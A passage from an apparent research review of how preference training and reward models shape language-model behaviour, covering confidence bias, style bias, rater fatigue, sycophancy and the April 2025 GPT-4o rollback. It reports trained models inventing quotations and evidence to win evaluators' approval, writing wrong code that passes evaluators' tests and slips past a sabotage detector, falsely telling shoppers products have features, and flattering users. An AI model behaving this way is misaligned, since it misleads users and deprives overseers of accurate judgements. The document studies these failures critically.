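The counts do not control for accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to signal their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of answers with strengtheners were right, compared with 32% of answers with hedges. If hedged answers were also less accurate in the rating data, even raters who cared only about accuracy would have rejected them more often.

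The OpenAssistant reward model made much sharper distinctions. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities with replies phrased in 30 different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, differences of this size imply the following win rates:

- plain over strengthener: σ(3.21) ≈ 96%
- strengthener over hedge: σ(2.67) ≈ 94%
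- plain over hedge: σ(5.88) ≈ 99.7%

The ratings show no preference this extreme. This does not prove that the reward model exaggerated its raters' preferences, because the two measurements used very different texts. In the datasets, a hedge is one phrase in a full answer, whereas according to the paper the test replies were little more than the phrase itself, such as "I think it's". A reward model trained on full answers may score such fragments erratically. Zhou and colleagues also tested only one reward model. Participants in the paper's user experiment relied on plain and emphatic statements about equally, so the model's low scores for strengtheners do not reflect distrust among readers.

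In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) report a seemingly contrary result for stated confidence. They used RewardBench, a public collection of chosen and rejected answers for testing reward models. They added an instruction before each question to rate confidence from 0 to 10, and a random score after each answer. For example, two otherwise identical copies of an answer about cleaning a car might end with "Confidence: 2" and "Confidence: 9".

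All the reward models the researchers tested favoured high scores (7 to 10) over low ones (0 to 3), to varying degrees. These included models trained with DPO, which assign rewards implicitly. The models preferred high scores on both chosen and rejected answers. When the researchers attached a high score to the rejected answer and a low score to the chosen one, the models picked the rejected answer much more often than they did without any scores.

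A reward model's preference for high confidence is only partly a fault. A good reward model should prefer high confidence when an answer is correct and low confidence when it is wrong, so rejected answers are the better test for bias. But an answer may have been rejected only because the other one was better, and high confidence in it could still be reasonable.

The two papers agree where their comparisons overlap. Leng and colleagues found that high confidence scored above low confidence, and the OpenAssistant model likewise scored strengtheners far above hedges. Only Zhou and colleagues compared these with a plain statement. Leng and colleagues did not test the same answer without a confidence score, so their results don't show whether a 9 raised the reward or a 2 lowered it.

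The prompts also differed. A confidence score is part of the task when the prompt asks for one, but an unrequested "I'm 100% certain" is out of place in an answer that names a capital city. When Leng and colleagues removed the request, the preference for high scores weakened but did not disappear.

This preference may come from a general association between confident language and good answers, which the reward models could have learned from ratings or from pretraining. Raters probably did not teach the preference directly, because datasets for training reward models generally lack prompts that ask for confidence scores.

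Training that followed these rewards would discourage phrases like "I'm not sure" without necessarily encouraging phrases like "I'm certain". The model would increasingly give answers without saying how confident it was, whether or not they were likely to be right. When a prompt asked for a confidence score, the model would tend to give a high one.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

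*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of controlled comparison to both people and reward models. It studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add one trait, then rewrote the result to remove it. The study compared only these two rewrites, not the original, so that any side effects of machine rewriting would appear in both versions.

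In the paper's example of a jargon rewrite, an answer saying that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The sycophancy rewrites answered opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, by validating the user's perspective and echoing the user's language. Such questions rarely have a factual answer, so these rewrites test a preference for validation more than a willingness to accept falsehoods.

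There were 100 pairs for each trait, and three people judged each pair. Four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters scored the same pairs, and the version with the higher score counted as the model's choice. Results for four of the traits were:

| Trait added | People chose it | Reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Structure | about as often as the models | 89.5% |
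| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly less often than people |

Reward models also chose vague rewrites about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. The paper's authors judged vagueness themselves, because the questions were about research on language processing and needed expert readers. Their preference for specific answers about their own field may not be typical of paid raters.

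These figures complicate the idea that raters reward polish, because people strongly preferred structure but usually rejected extra length and jargon when the content stayed the same. Hosking and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.53 between complexity and quality, but their instruction asked models to write like experts, which could have changed the content as well as the vocabulary. The appendix of the paper reporting the structure result prints the same prompt for removing structure as for removing agreement. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that prompt, the supposedly unstructured versions may have kept some of their lists.

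Across all the traits, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of that conflict comes from noise in the human votes. The paper measures agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people tossing coins would average

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 75%

Agreement among the human raters was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, no higher than three raters flipping coins would produce. It was higher for jargon (77.3%), structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%). For length and sycophancy, the majority choice on a single pair is therefore a poor guide to what another three people would choose, and even a perfect model of human preferences would often fail to match it. The overall rates in the table are more informative because chance variation partly cancels out over a hundred pairs.

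People and reward models disagreed on more than 50% of the jargon pairs. Two raters who independently chose the jargon version 20.9% and 47.5% of the time would disagree on about 49% of pairs. The reward models were therefore no better than chance at identifying the pairs in which people preferred the jargon version.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly the amount of a trait in an answer correlated with that answer being chosen. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation was slightly negative for people (−0.12) and moderately positive for a reward model (+0.36). The average for people combines opposing preferences, since their liking for structure partly offsets their dislike of jargon and length.

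The researchers then gave the pairs to three general chat models acting as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These AI judges chose the sycophantic rewrites about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. They also differed sharply from people on length and vagueness. A developer who collected preferences from these judges instead of people would have recorded a strong preference for validation, when people were indifferent to it. An 80% win rate implies a reward gap of about 1.39, while the human raters' choices imply a gap of about zero. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may behave differently.

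### How much comes from people

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that standard training turns small irregularities in rating data into exaggerated preferences. To test this, they examined 2,500 answer pairs from Skywork, the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one answer was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

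Reward models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time, compared with 65.5% in their training data. But people shown the controlled rewrites chose structure as often as the models did, so the models seem to have learned a real human preference. The 65.5% figure probably understates that preference, because answers in ordinary pairs differ in many other ways that can outweigh formatting.

For jargon, by contrast, the reward models chose the answer containing it 47.5% of the time, less often than in their training data but more than twice as often as people did in the controlled test. This is probably because technical words often accompany informative answers. Raters who want the information will choose answers with jargon in them, and a reward model trained only on those choices cannot easily learn that the jargon was a drawback. The data contain too few pairs that separate vocabulary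 from substance, so this can happen even if neither the raters nor the learning method is biased. Bharadwaj and colleagues later narrowed the difference between reward models and people by adding such pairs.

The results for length and vagueness are better evidence that the reward models are at fault. The correlation between each trait and the chosen answer was about the same in the training pairs as in the new human judgements, but the reward models favoured both traits considerably more than either set of choices did. Something other than the raters' average choices must have contributed, possibly the language model each reward model started from or some other feature that tends to occur with length.

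All of these comparisons depend on the Skywork labels recording human choices. The paper describes them that way, but the collection combines several datasets made by different methods, and some of the labels may come from models. If so, the reward models may have learned preferences that came from other models and that no rater expressed.

Human raters are more responsible than reward models for missed factual errors. The crowdworkers in Hosking's study overlooked these errors with no reward model involved, and a reward model that reproduced their judgements perfectly would overlook them too. Human raters also slightly favour agreement and slightly penalise expressions of doubt, although neither Sharma nor Zhou and their colleagues could fully separate these preferences from accuracy.

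Better instructions may reduce the bias that comes from human raters. Hosking and colleagues collected a second set of quality scores from crowdworkers who had first checked the outputs for errors. These scores reflected the errors more closely than scores from people who rated quality alone. Raters seem to give mistakes more weight when they have just looked for them, but this helps only with the mistakes they find.

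### The rater's state

These audits mostly treat a rater's preferences as stable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that they may change with working conditions. Raters who have spent hours under pressure or reading distressing material might reward different answers than they would when rested. The paper proposes a plan for testing this hypothesis but does not report an effect.

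The argument starts from the fact that a reward model fits an average over all the states in which people gave their ratings. Suppose that rested raters choose the answer that agrees with the user in 45% of mixed pairs, and strained raters choose it in 65%. If one rating in ten comes from a strained person, agreement wins

0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 65% = 47%

and the implied reward gap is −0.12. If six in ten do, agreement wins 57% and the gap becomes +0.28. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would only measure the 57% more precisely.

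Differences in raters' moods largely cancel out if they are random and favour no particular kind of answer, but a lasting bias in one direction does not, even when each rater works independently. Raters who share the same conditions, such as an exhausting shift, may also make the same mistakes. If the errors of ten such raters have a correlation of 0.5, their ratings provide only as much information as those of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent raters. They would also tend to agree with one another, so the distorted ratings could pass a quality check based on agreement.

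Raters often reverse their own earlier choices, but random reversals are not enough to support this hypothesis, which requires strain to push choices in a consistent direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, and much less from people who compare ordinary answers. Those who compare answers could also experience strain if they rotate between the two jobs or if some of the conversations they compare are distressing.

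One proposal is to look for possible traces of rater fatigue in models' answers, such as intense emotional validation that comes early and takes up much of the reply. That would be weak evidence, since raters might like validation even when rested, and AI judges, which don't tire, often chose it in Bharadwaj's test. A more direct test would give the same raters randomly assigned pairs of answers at the start and end of a shift, and compare how often they chose the agreeing or validating answer. Existing datasets rarely permit this, because they often lack reliable rater identities and almost never record workload, breaks or what each person had read beforehand.

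## Comparisons of models before and after preference training

Comparing a starting model with the trained one isolates the effect of preference-based training only if nothing else changed between the two, and often something else did. Suppose a pretrained model hedges in 30% of its answers, a version fine-tuned on example answers hedges in 12%, and a version then trained on preferences hedges in 10%. Comparing the first with the last would suggest that preference-based training reduced hedging by 20 percentage points, when 18 of those points came from fine-tuning on example answers. This mistake is easy to make with commercial models, because a company may release only the pretrained model and the finished assistant.

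Even a well-controlled comparison may not show which part of preference-based training caused a change, since the training combines raters' judgements, a reward model, a set of prompts and a certain amount of optimisation. To separate their effects, researchers need another training run that changes only one of them, such as the reward model. They also need to measure accuracy, because a model that sounds more confident after training may simply be right more often.

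### Persuasiveness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers more convincing without making them more accurate. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage (around 5,000 tokens) and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average. Before RLHF, both models had learned to imitate example answers.

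The researchers trained the reading model in two runs, each with a different reward model. The "task-specific" reward model learned from verdicts that people had given, without a time limit, on answers and arguments of the same kind. The "general" one learned from about 39,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena. The programming run used no reward model. Instead, the model received a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

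Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computing or electronics judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. All the judges earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an output came from the starting model or the trained one. They rated how confident they were that each output was correct. The researchers counted ratings above 50% as approval and all others, including "unsure", as rejection.

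| Training run | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the runs. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, roughly 100 per run, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

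The first two columns show where the extra approval went. Let w be the rise in the share of all outputs that are wrong and approved, and r the rise in the share that are right and approved. If accuracy stays the same, approval rises by w + r and the rate of wrong verdicts rises by w − r. For programming,

w + r = 14.3 and w − r = 14.4, so w ≈ 14.4 and r ≈ 0

Nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the general reward, approval of wrong answers rose by 8.4 points and approval of right answers by 1.0. With the task-specific reward, approval of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points, approval of right answers fell by 4.8, and evaluators' verdicts were less accurate than random guessing.

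Most evaluators, between 71% and 90% depending on the run, made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, so the results do not come from a few easily misled people. Evaluators also tried at least as hard on those outputs. They used the full three minutes on both models' answers to the reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

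The evaluators' written reasons indicate how the model changed after training. Both reading models made up evidence, but the starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The starting model also tended to contradict itself, for example by starting to defend answer A and ending up defending B. The trained model argued more consistently for the wrong answer, and its causal reasoning errors were harder to spot.

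The trained model's programs contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They were also harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on the three to five tests they wrote themselves. Wrong programs often passed all of these tests. One passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but the evaluator found its error easily because the code was clearly laid out. An automatic method that had almost perfectly identified sabotaged code from a deliberately corrupted model did little better than chance on the trained model's programs.

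As a control, which most comparisons lack, Wen and colleagues also trained the same starting models with a reward for being correct and had people judge a subset of 160 questions. Accuracy rose, while approval of wrong outputs rose much less than in the original runs. So the size of the original increase depended on the choice of reward, not just on reinforcement learning. On the reading task, the model rewarded for correct choices did not write better arguments for them, and evaluators often answered "unsure".

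In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the original experiments and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that these experiments are not good evidence that an ordinary training run produces such behaviour.

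Two details in the paper give further reasons for caution. The programming reward involved no human ratings, and a model rewarded for passing two easy tests can be expected to pass the easy tests that evaluators write. For the reading task, the paper's summary of the training data lists the question and the answer options as the model's input, but not the passage. Some of the arguments quote from the passage, so the model may have seen part of it. But if either the model or the reward model lacked the passage during training, inventing plausible evidence would have been one of the few ways to earn a reward.

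The human judgements still show that training can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate, and that people may not notice even when they are paid to judge correctly. These judgements are weak evidence of how often this happens in a well-built system, and the effect sizes in the table should not be assumed to apply to commercial assistants.

### Stated confidence

The reward models in the study by Leng and colleagues favoured answers with high confidence scores. To see whether trained models also gave higher scores, the researchers compared two pairs of public models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. One pair was a Llama 3 8B model before and after training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. The other was Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. Each model rated its confidence in every answer from 0 to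 10. In both pairs, the starting model used a range of scores, while the trained model gave mostly high ones.

Higher confidence is a fault only if accuracy doesn't rise to match it. Leng and colleagues therefore ran PPO on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and measured accuracy and expected calibration error on six sets of questions, with answers given both directly and with step-by-step reasoning. They state that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in their figures for Llama 3, the calibration error fell in nine of the twelve comparisons. For Mistral it hardly changed, usually by less than 0.02.

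These results are compatible with rising confidence. If a model is overconfident in every group of answers, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the error to the accuracy recovers the average confidence. The table does this for some of the Llama 3 results:

| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), step by step | 54.8% → 73.9% | 0.437 → 0.257 | 98.5% → 99.6% |
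| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), direct | 71.8% → 76.4% | 0.208 → 0.173 | 92.6% → 93.7% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), direct | 41.1% → 46.5% | 0.461 → 0.425 | 87.3% → 89.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), step by step | 41.7% → 41.1% | 0.444 → 0.473 | 86.1% → 88.4% |

Under this assumption, average confidence rose in all twelve Llama 3 comparisons, by between 0.2 and 2.3 percentage points. Accuracy usually rose by more, so the error shrank. The error grew only when accuracy fell or barely moved. The starting model was right about 41% of the time on TruthfulQA, but its confidence scores already averaged close to 90%, so preference-based training cannot have caused most of the overconfidence.

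The reward model's bias towards high confidence scores has little opportunity to affect ordinary PPO training, because the prompts do not include a request for a confidence score. Leng and colleagues repeated PPO with the same reward model but added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The calibration error on direct TruthfulQA answers rose to 0.548, which implies an average confidence of about 99%. On CommonsenseQA it rose to 0.222, although accuracy was slightly higher than after ordinary PPO.

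After this run, the confidence scores also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. On CommonsenseQA, it fell from an already poor 0.59 in the starting model to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The two PPO runs differed only in the request for confidence scores, so this is good evidence that the reward model's bias can pass into the trained model's behaviour. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the effect may be much weaker if a developer never rewards confidence scores in this way.

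### Hedges and strengtheners

Zhou and colleagues compared the wording of answers from models at different stages of training. They gave the models multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects and usually told them to signal how certain they were. OpenAI's GPT-3 family included one model for each stage: davinci (pretrained only), text-davinci-002 (fine-tuned on examples) and text-davinci-003 (trained with RLHF). The first two used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while text-davinci-003 did the opposite.

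The reversal from more hedges to more strengtheners appears at the stage expected if preference training caused it, but the three models were separate commercial releases and may have differed in other ways. Llama 2 showed a similar reversal between its pretrained and chat versions, but the chat version had both fine-tuning on examples and RLHF, so their effects cannot be separated. Some finished assistants, including the smallest Llama 2 chat model and Anthropic's lightweight Claude Instant, still used more hedges than strengtheners.

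When models were instructed to signal their certainty, raters and the reward model both preferred strengtheners such as "I'm certain" to hedges such as "I'm not sure". In the ratings that Zhou and colleagues analysed, people preferred plain statements to strengtheners. The instruction probably explains the difference, because it ruled out plain statements. Without it, only about 5% of the finished assistants' answers contained a marker of certainty or doubt, so the balance between strengtheners and hedges affected few replies in ordinary use.

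### Claims that lose touch with the model's own estimates

An assistant can also mislead by asserting something that its own probabilities do not support. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, borrowed their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. To measure this, they compared what a model claims with what it appears to believe. They put a statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, p. They then recorded whether its reply to a user claimed that the statement was true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). The index is

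BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated. Because the formula ignores the sign of r, a model that systematically claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0. Liang and colleagues classify that as lying, since a liar has to keep track of the truth.

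For example, a model might give four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. If it claims that the first two are true and the last two are false, the correlation between its probabilities and its claims is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims that the third is also true, the correlation falls to 0.66 and the index rises to 0.34.

The main test was an online shop. A customer wants a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and can see only the prices. The assistant also has a table of product details. For the cheapest product, the researchers set the table to show that the feature was present, absent or not specified. An honest reply to the last two would disappoint the customer. They tested Llama models that an earlier project had trained with RLHF to increase user satisfaction, and compared them with the same models before that training. Llama 3 8B claimed that the product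 had the feature in the following shares of cases:

| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. After training, the model made many more positive claims even when it gave them a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training weakened the link between the model's beliefs and its claims more than it damaged the beliefs themselves. In their data, more than 80% of the trained model's replies received the highest satisfaction rating, a much larger share than before training.

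The paper also used OpenAI's o3-mini to look for four kinds of misleading language, all of which became more common in the shop scenario after preference training. Statements that were literally true but misleading, which the paper calls paltering, rose by 57.8%. Unverified claims rose by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and "weasel words" such as "may help in some cases" by 26.8%. Weasel words overlap with hedging, so a model can become less truthful without becoming more assertive in every respect.

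Paltering also harmed customers' decisions more after training. In a regression controlling for the other three kinds of language, it lowered the value of what the customer bought by 0.49 units before RLHF and 0.89 after. Weasel words lowered the value slightly before training and had no clear effect afterwards.

The increases were much smaller outside the shopping scenarios. Across 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, each of the four rose by about 8 to 10%, and on political questions by about 4 to 10%. The effect may have been strongest in the shopping scenarios because they came from the same earlier project as the trained models. The labels are also uncertain. People who judged the same texts agreed with one another barely more often than chance would predict (0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although the AI judge matched the majority verdict in 70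 to 90% of cases. The false claims about products are firmer evidence, because the researchers had set the facts themselves.

By design, honesty sometimes lowered customers' approval of the assistant in the study's shop, and customers could not check claims before rating them. The study therefore shows what can happen when a model is trained for immediate satisfaction under those conditions. It does not show the typical effect of RLHF, particularly where a developer also rewards accuracy.

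### Agreement

Sharma and colleagues had access to something outsiders usually lack: a commercial model, Claude 2, at successive points in its reinforcement learning. They followed three forms of sycophancy:

- feedback sycophancy: praising a poem, argument or solution more when the user likes it than when the user dislikes it
- answer sycophancy: becoming less accurate when the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts the right one
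- mimicry sycophancy: repeating a user's mistake, for example by analysing a John Donne poem as the work of Sylvia Plath when the model can identify the real author

Feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased during training. Answer sycophancy, the form closest to endorsing a false belief, did not show the same growth. All three forms already existed when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or fine-tuning on examples must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues note that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it during training, but it persisted.

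In a test of best-of-N selection, the researchers sampled up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, and used the same Claude 2 reward model to pick the best. Answer sycophancy and mimicry sycophancy both fell as the number of sampled answers increased. By contrast, mimicry sycophancy grew when developers used the reward model for reinforcement learning.

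Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning can give different results. Best-of-N selects among answers to the test prompts, so a fall in mimicry means that answers without the user's mistake tended to score higher on those prompts. Reinforcement learning changes the model using a different mixture of prompts, and habits rewarded there can spread to questions about poems. The two experiments also began with different models. The results therefore fit poorly with the claim that the reward model always scored agreement higher, and better with the claim that its scoring varied by prompt and that training spread some of the habits it rewarded to other prompts.

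Sharma and colleagues also tried to build a less sycophantic judge from the same reward model. Before each conversation, they inserted an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Selecting answers with this version consistently produced less sycophancy than selecting them with the original. So even where the original reward model reduced sycophancy overall, it left some that a better judge would have removed.

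In a harder test, researchers told a model to agree with misconceptions and drew 4,096 answers for each one. The Claude 2 reward model then chose the answer it rated highest. On the hardest misconceptions, its choice was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%, because the remaining misconceptions had no truthful answer among the 4,096. The 75% rate is high, but the model had been told to agree, and its answers were more sycophantic before selection.

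A more recent experiment by Blank and colleagues on OLMo 3 7B fits the same pattern as the results for Claude 2, a model from 2023. The OLMo model already gave way to some objections before DPO, and DPO more than doubled how often it did so, though this training used no human ratings.

### Questions and checks on understanding

An assistant that answers at once may sound more competent than one that first asks what the user means. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied three ways people check or show understanding in conversation. A clarifying question resolves a possible misunderstanding, a follow-up question asks for more information, and an acknowledgement such as "I see" shows that the listener understood. In one of their examples, a language student describes being leader of the class, "like the president or mayor". The human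 teacher asks whether this means a head girl, while GPT-3.5 congratulates the student on having such a big responsibility.

The researchers took 100 human conversations from each of three settings: emotional support, language teaching and persuasion to donate to charity. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the human and machine messages. On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain one of the three acts.

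That figure is the average of three reductions: 64.3% for follow-up questions, 83.4% for acknowledgements and 84.8% for clarifying questions. The gap between people and the model varied widely by setting. In emotional support, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of their messages and the model in 10.8%. In teaching, the rates were almost equal, at 12.0% and 11.6%. The paper's own rates for the three settings imply an average reduction of about 48% for follow-up questions, less than the stated 64.3%, so the headline figure is best treated as approximate. Because the comparison is between a finished assistant and people, it cannot show which stage of training produced the gap, or whether the starting model asked more questions.

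Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in two stages, first on example conversations and then with DPO, and tested it on the emotional support conversations. They counted each act and measured whether it came at the same points as in the human conversation. To measure this timing, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. Scores here are multiplied by 100, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

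| Act | Share of messages, before → after DPO | Kappa with humans, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 20.0% → 16.0% | 18.5 → 15.3 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.1% → 19.1% | 26.9 → 19.3 |
| Clarifying question | 0.5% → 0.9% | 12.4 → 9.8 |

After preference training, only follow-up questions became rarer. Acknowledgements rose well above the human rate of 12.9%, and clarifying questions remained too rare for the change to mean much. The timing of all three moved further from the human pattern, but each shift was small compared with its margin of error.

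The trend is clearer in measurements taken during training. The researchers saved ten versions of the model in each stage. More training on examples had no consistent effect on kappa, but kappa tended to fall for every act as DPO continued, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. The preferences came from UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset, so the experiment does not show whether training on human ratings would also lower kappa.

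A second comparison used 7-billion-parameter Llama models that other researchers had trained on a mixture of human feedback datasets. After PPO, the three acts became 7.0% less frequent on average and kappa fell by 39.0%. After DPO, the falls were 12.1% and 42.5%. Preference-based training thus modestly reduced how often these models checked or showed understanding, and had a much larger effect on whether they did so where a person would have. Both drops in frequency are far too small to account for the 77.5% gap. Even before preference training, the Mistral model asked fewer follow-up questions than people did.

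The preference data may help explain the decline. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that judging one reply at a time favours immediately useful replies, while the benefit of a good question appears only later in the conversation. However, the comparison includes every kind of question and does not control for the quality of the rest of the answer.

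Prompting GPT-3.5 to ask more questions increased the number it asked but did not solve the problem of timing. When the researchers told it to clarify, follow up and acknowledge like a trained therapist, follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of its messages, one and a half times as many as the human supporters asked. Kappa for these questions improved from 12.5 to 26.4, still below the 35.7 that two human counsellors reached when they wrote replies independently. Clarifying questions rose from none to 1.2%, but their placement matched that of the human ones no better than chance.

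## Evidence from deployed assistants

Most experiments described so far used small open models or paid raters. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and OpenAI trained it partly on their clicks. That month the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

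### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. For each one, staff often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in a single model. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. In its longer account, dated 2 May 2025, OpenAI lists among them an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal can be useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

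The updated GPT-4o did well in most of OpenAI's checks before launch. Automated tests on stored prompts generally looked good, and in an A/B test, the small group of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and their instructions did not mention sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

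The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, the same kind of reaction that the training had just begun to reward. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would have done well in the test. A set of stored prompts containing false beliefs would have been a more independent check.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the withdrawn model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Most experiments measure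 agreement with false beliefs, but much of this behaviour has little to do with facts, so the episode involves a broader kind of sycophancy.

### What caused it

OpenAI knows first-hand which signals it added, which tests it ran and what its testers told it, but it is less certain about the cause of the sycophancy. In its May account, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes that these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. Neither account describes retraining the same model without the thumbs signal, which would settle the question.

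The arithmetic of combined rewards shows how harmless-looking changes could have this result. When a developer adds several signals together, the overall reward gap is the sum of each signal's gap times its weight. The battery example gave a gap of −0.41 for agreement when independent people rated the answers and +1.39 when believers rated replies to their own prompts. Suppose that the main signal behaves like the independent raters and the thumbs signal like the believers:

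overall gap = main weight × (−0.41) + thumbs weight × 1.39

The weights below are invented because OpenAI has not published its own. The last column applies the formula for ideal training at β = 10 to a starting model that agrees 40% of the time.

| Training | Main weight | Thumbs weight | Overall gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.8 | 0 | −0.33 | 2% |
| Thumbs signal added | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.05 | 29% |
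| Main signal halved | 0.4 | 0 | −0.16 | 11% |
| Both changes | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.11 | 68% |

Either change alone leaves the model less agreeable than it was at the start, but together they make it much more agreeable. A developer who tested the two changes separately, and only for general quality, could easily miss this. OpenAI tested many of its changes one at a time, so a sycophancy test on those versions might have shown how much the thumbs signal contributed.

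OpenAI's two accounts describe thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback differently. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, presents it as a normal part of training and blames the update on too much attention to short-term reactions. The May account calls it an addition. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the feedback in this way before, despite collecting it for a couple of years. Both descriptions could be right if earlier models learned from the feedback less directly, for example through the data for a reward model, but OpenAI does not explain the difference.

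People who click the feedback buttons are nearly always rating replies to their own prompts, so the April update fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about self-rated prompts. The update does not test the conjecture, though, because memory handling and the training data changed at the same time.

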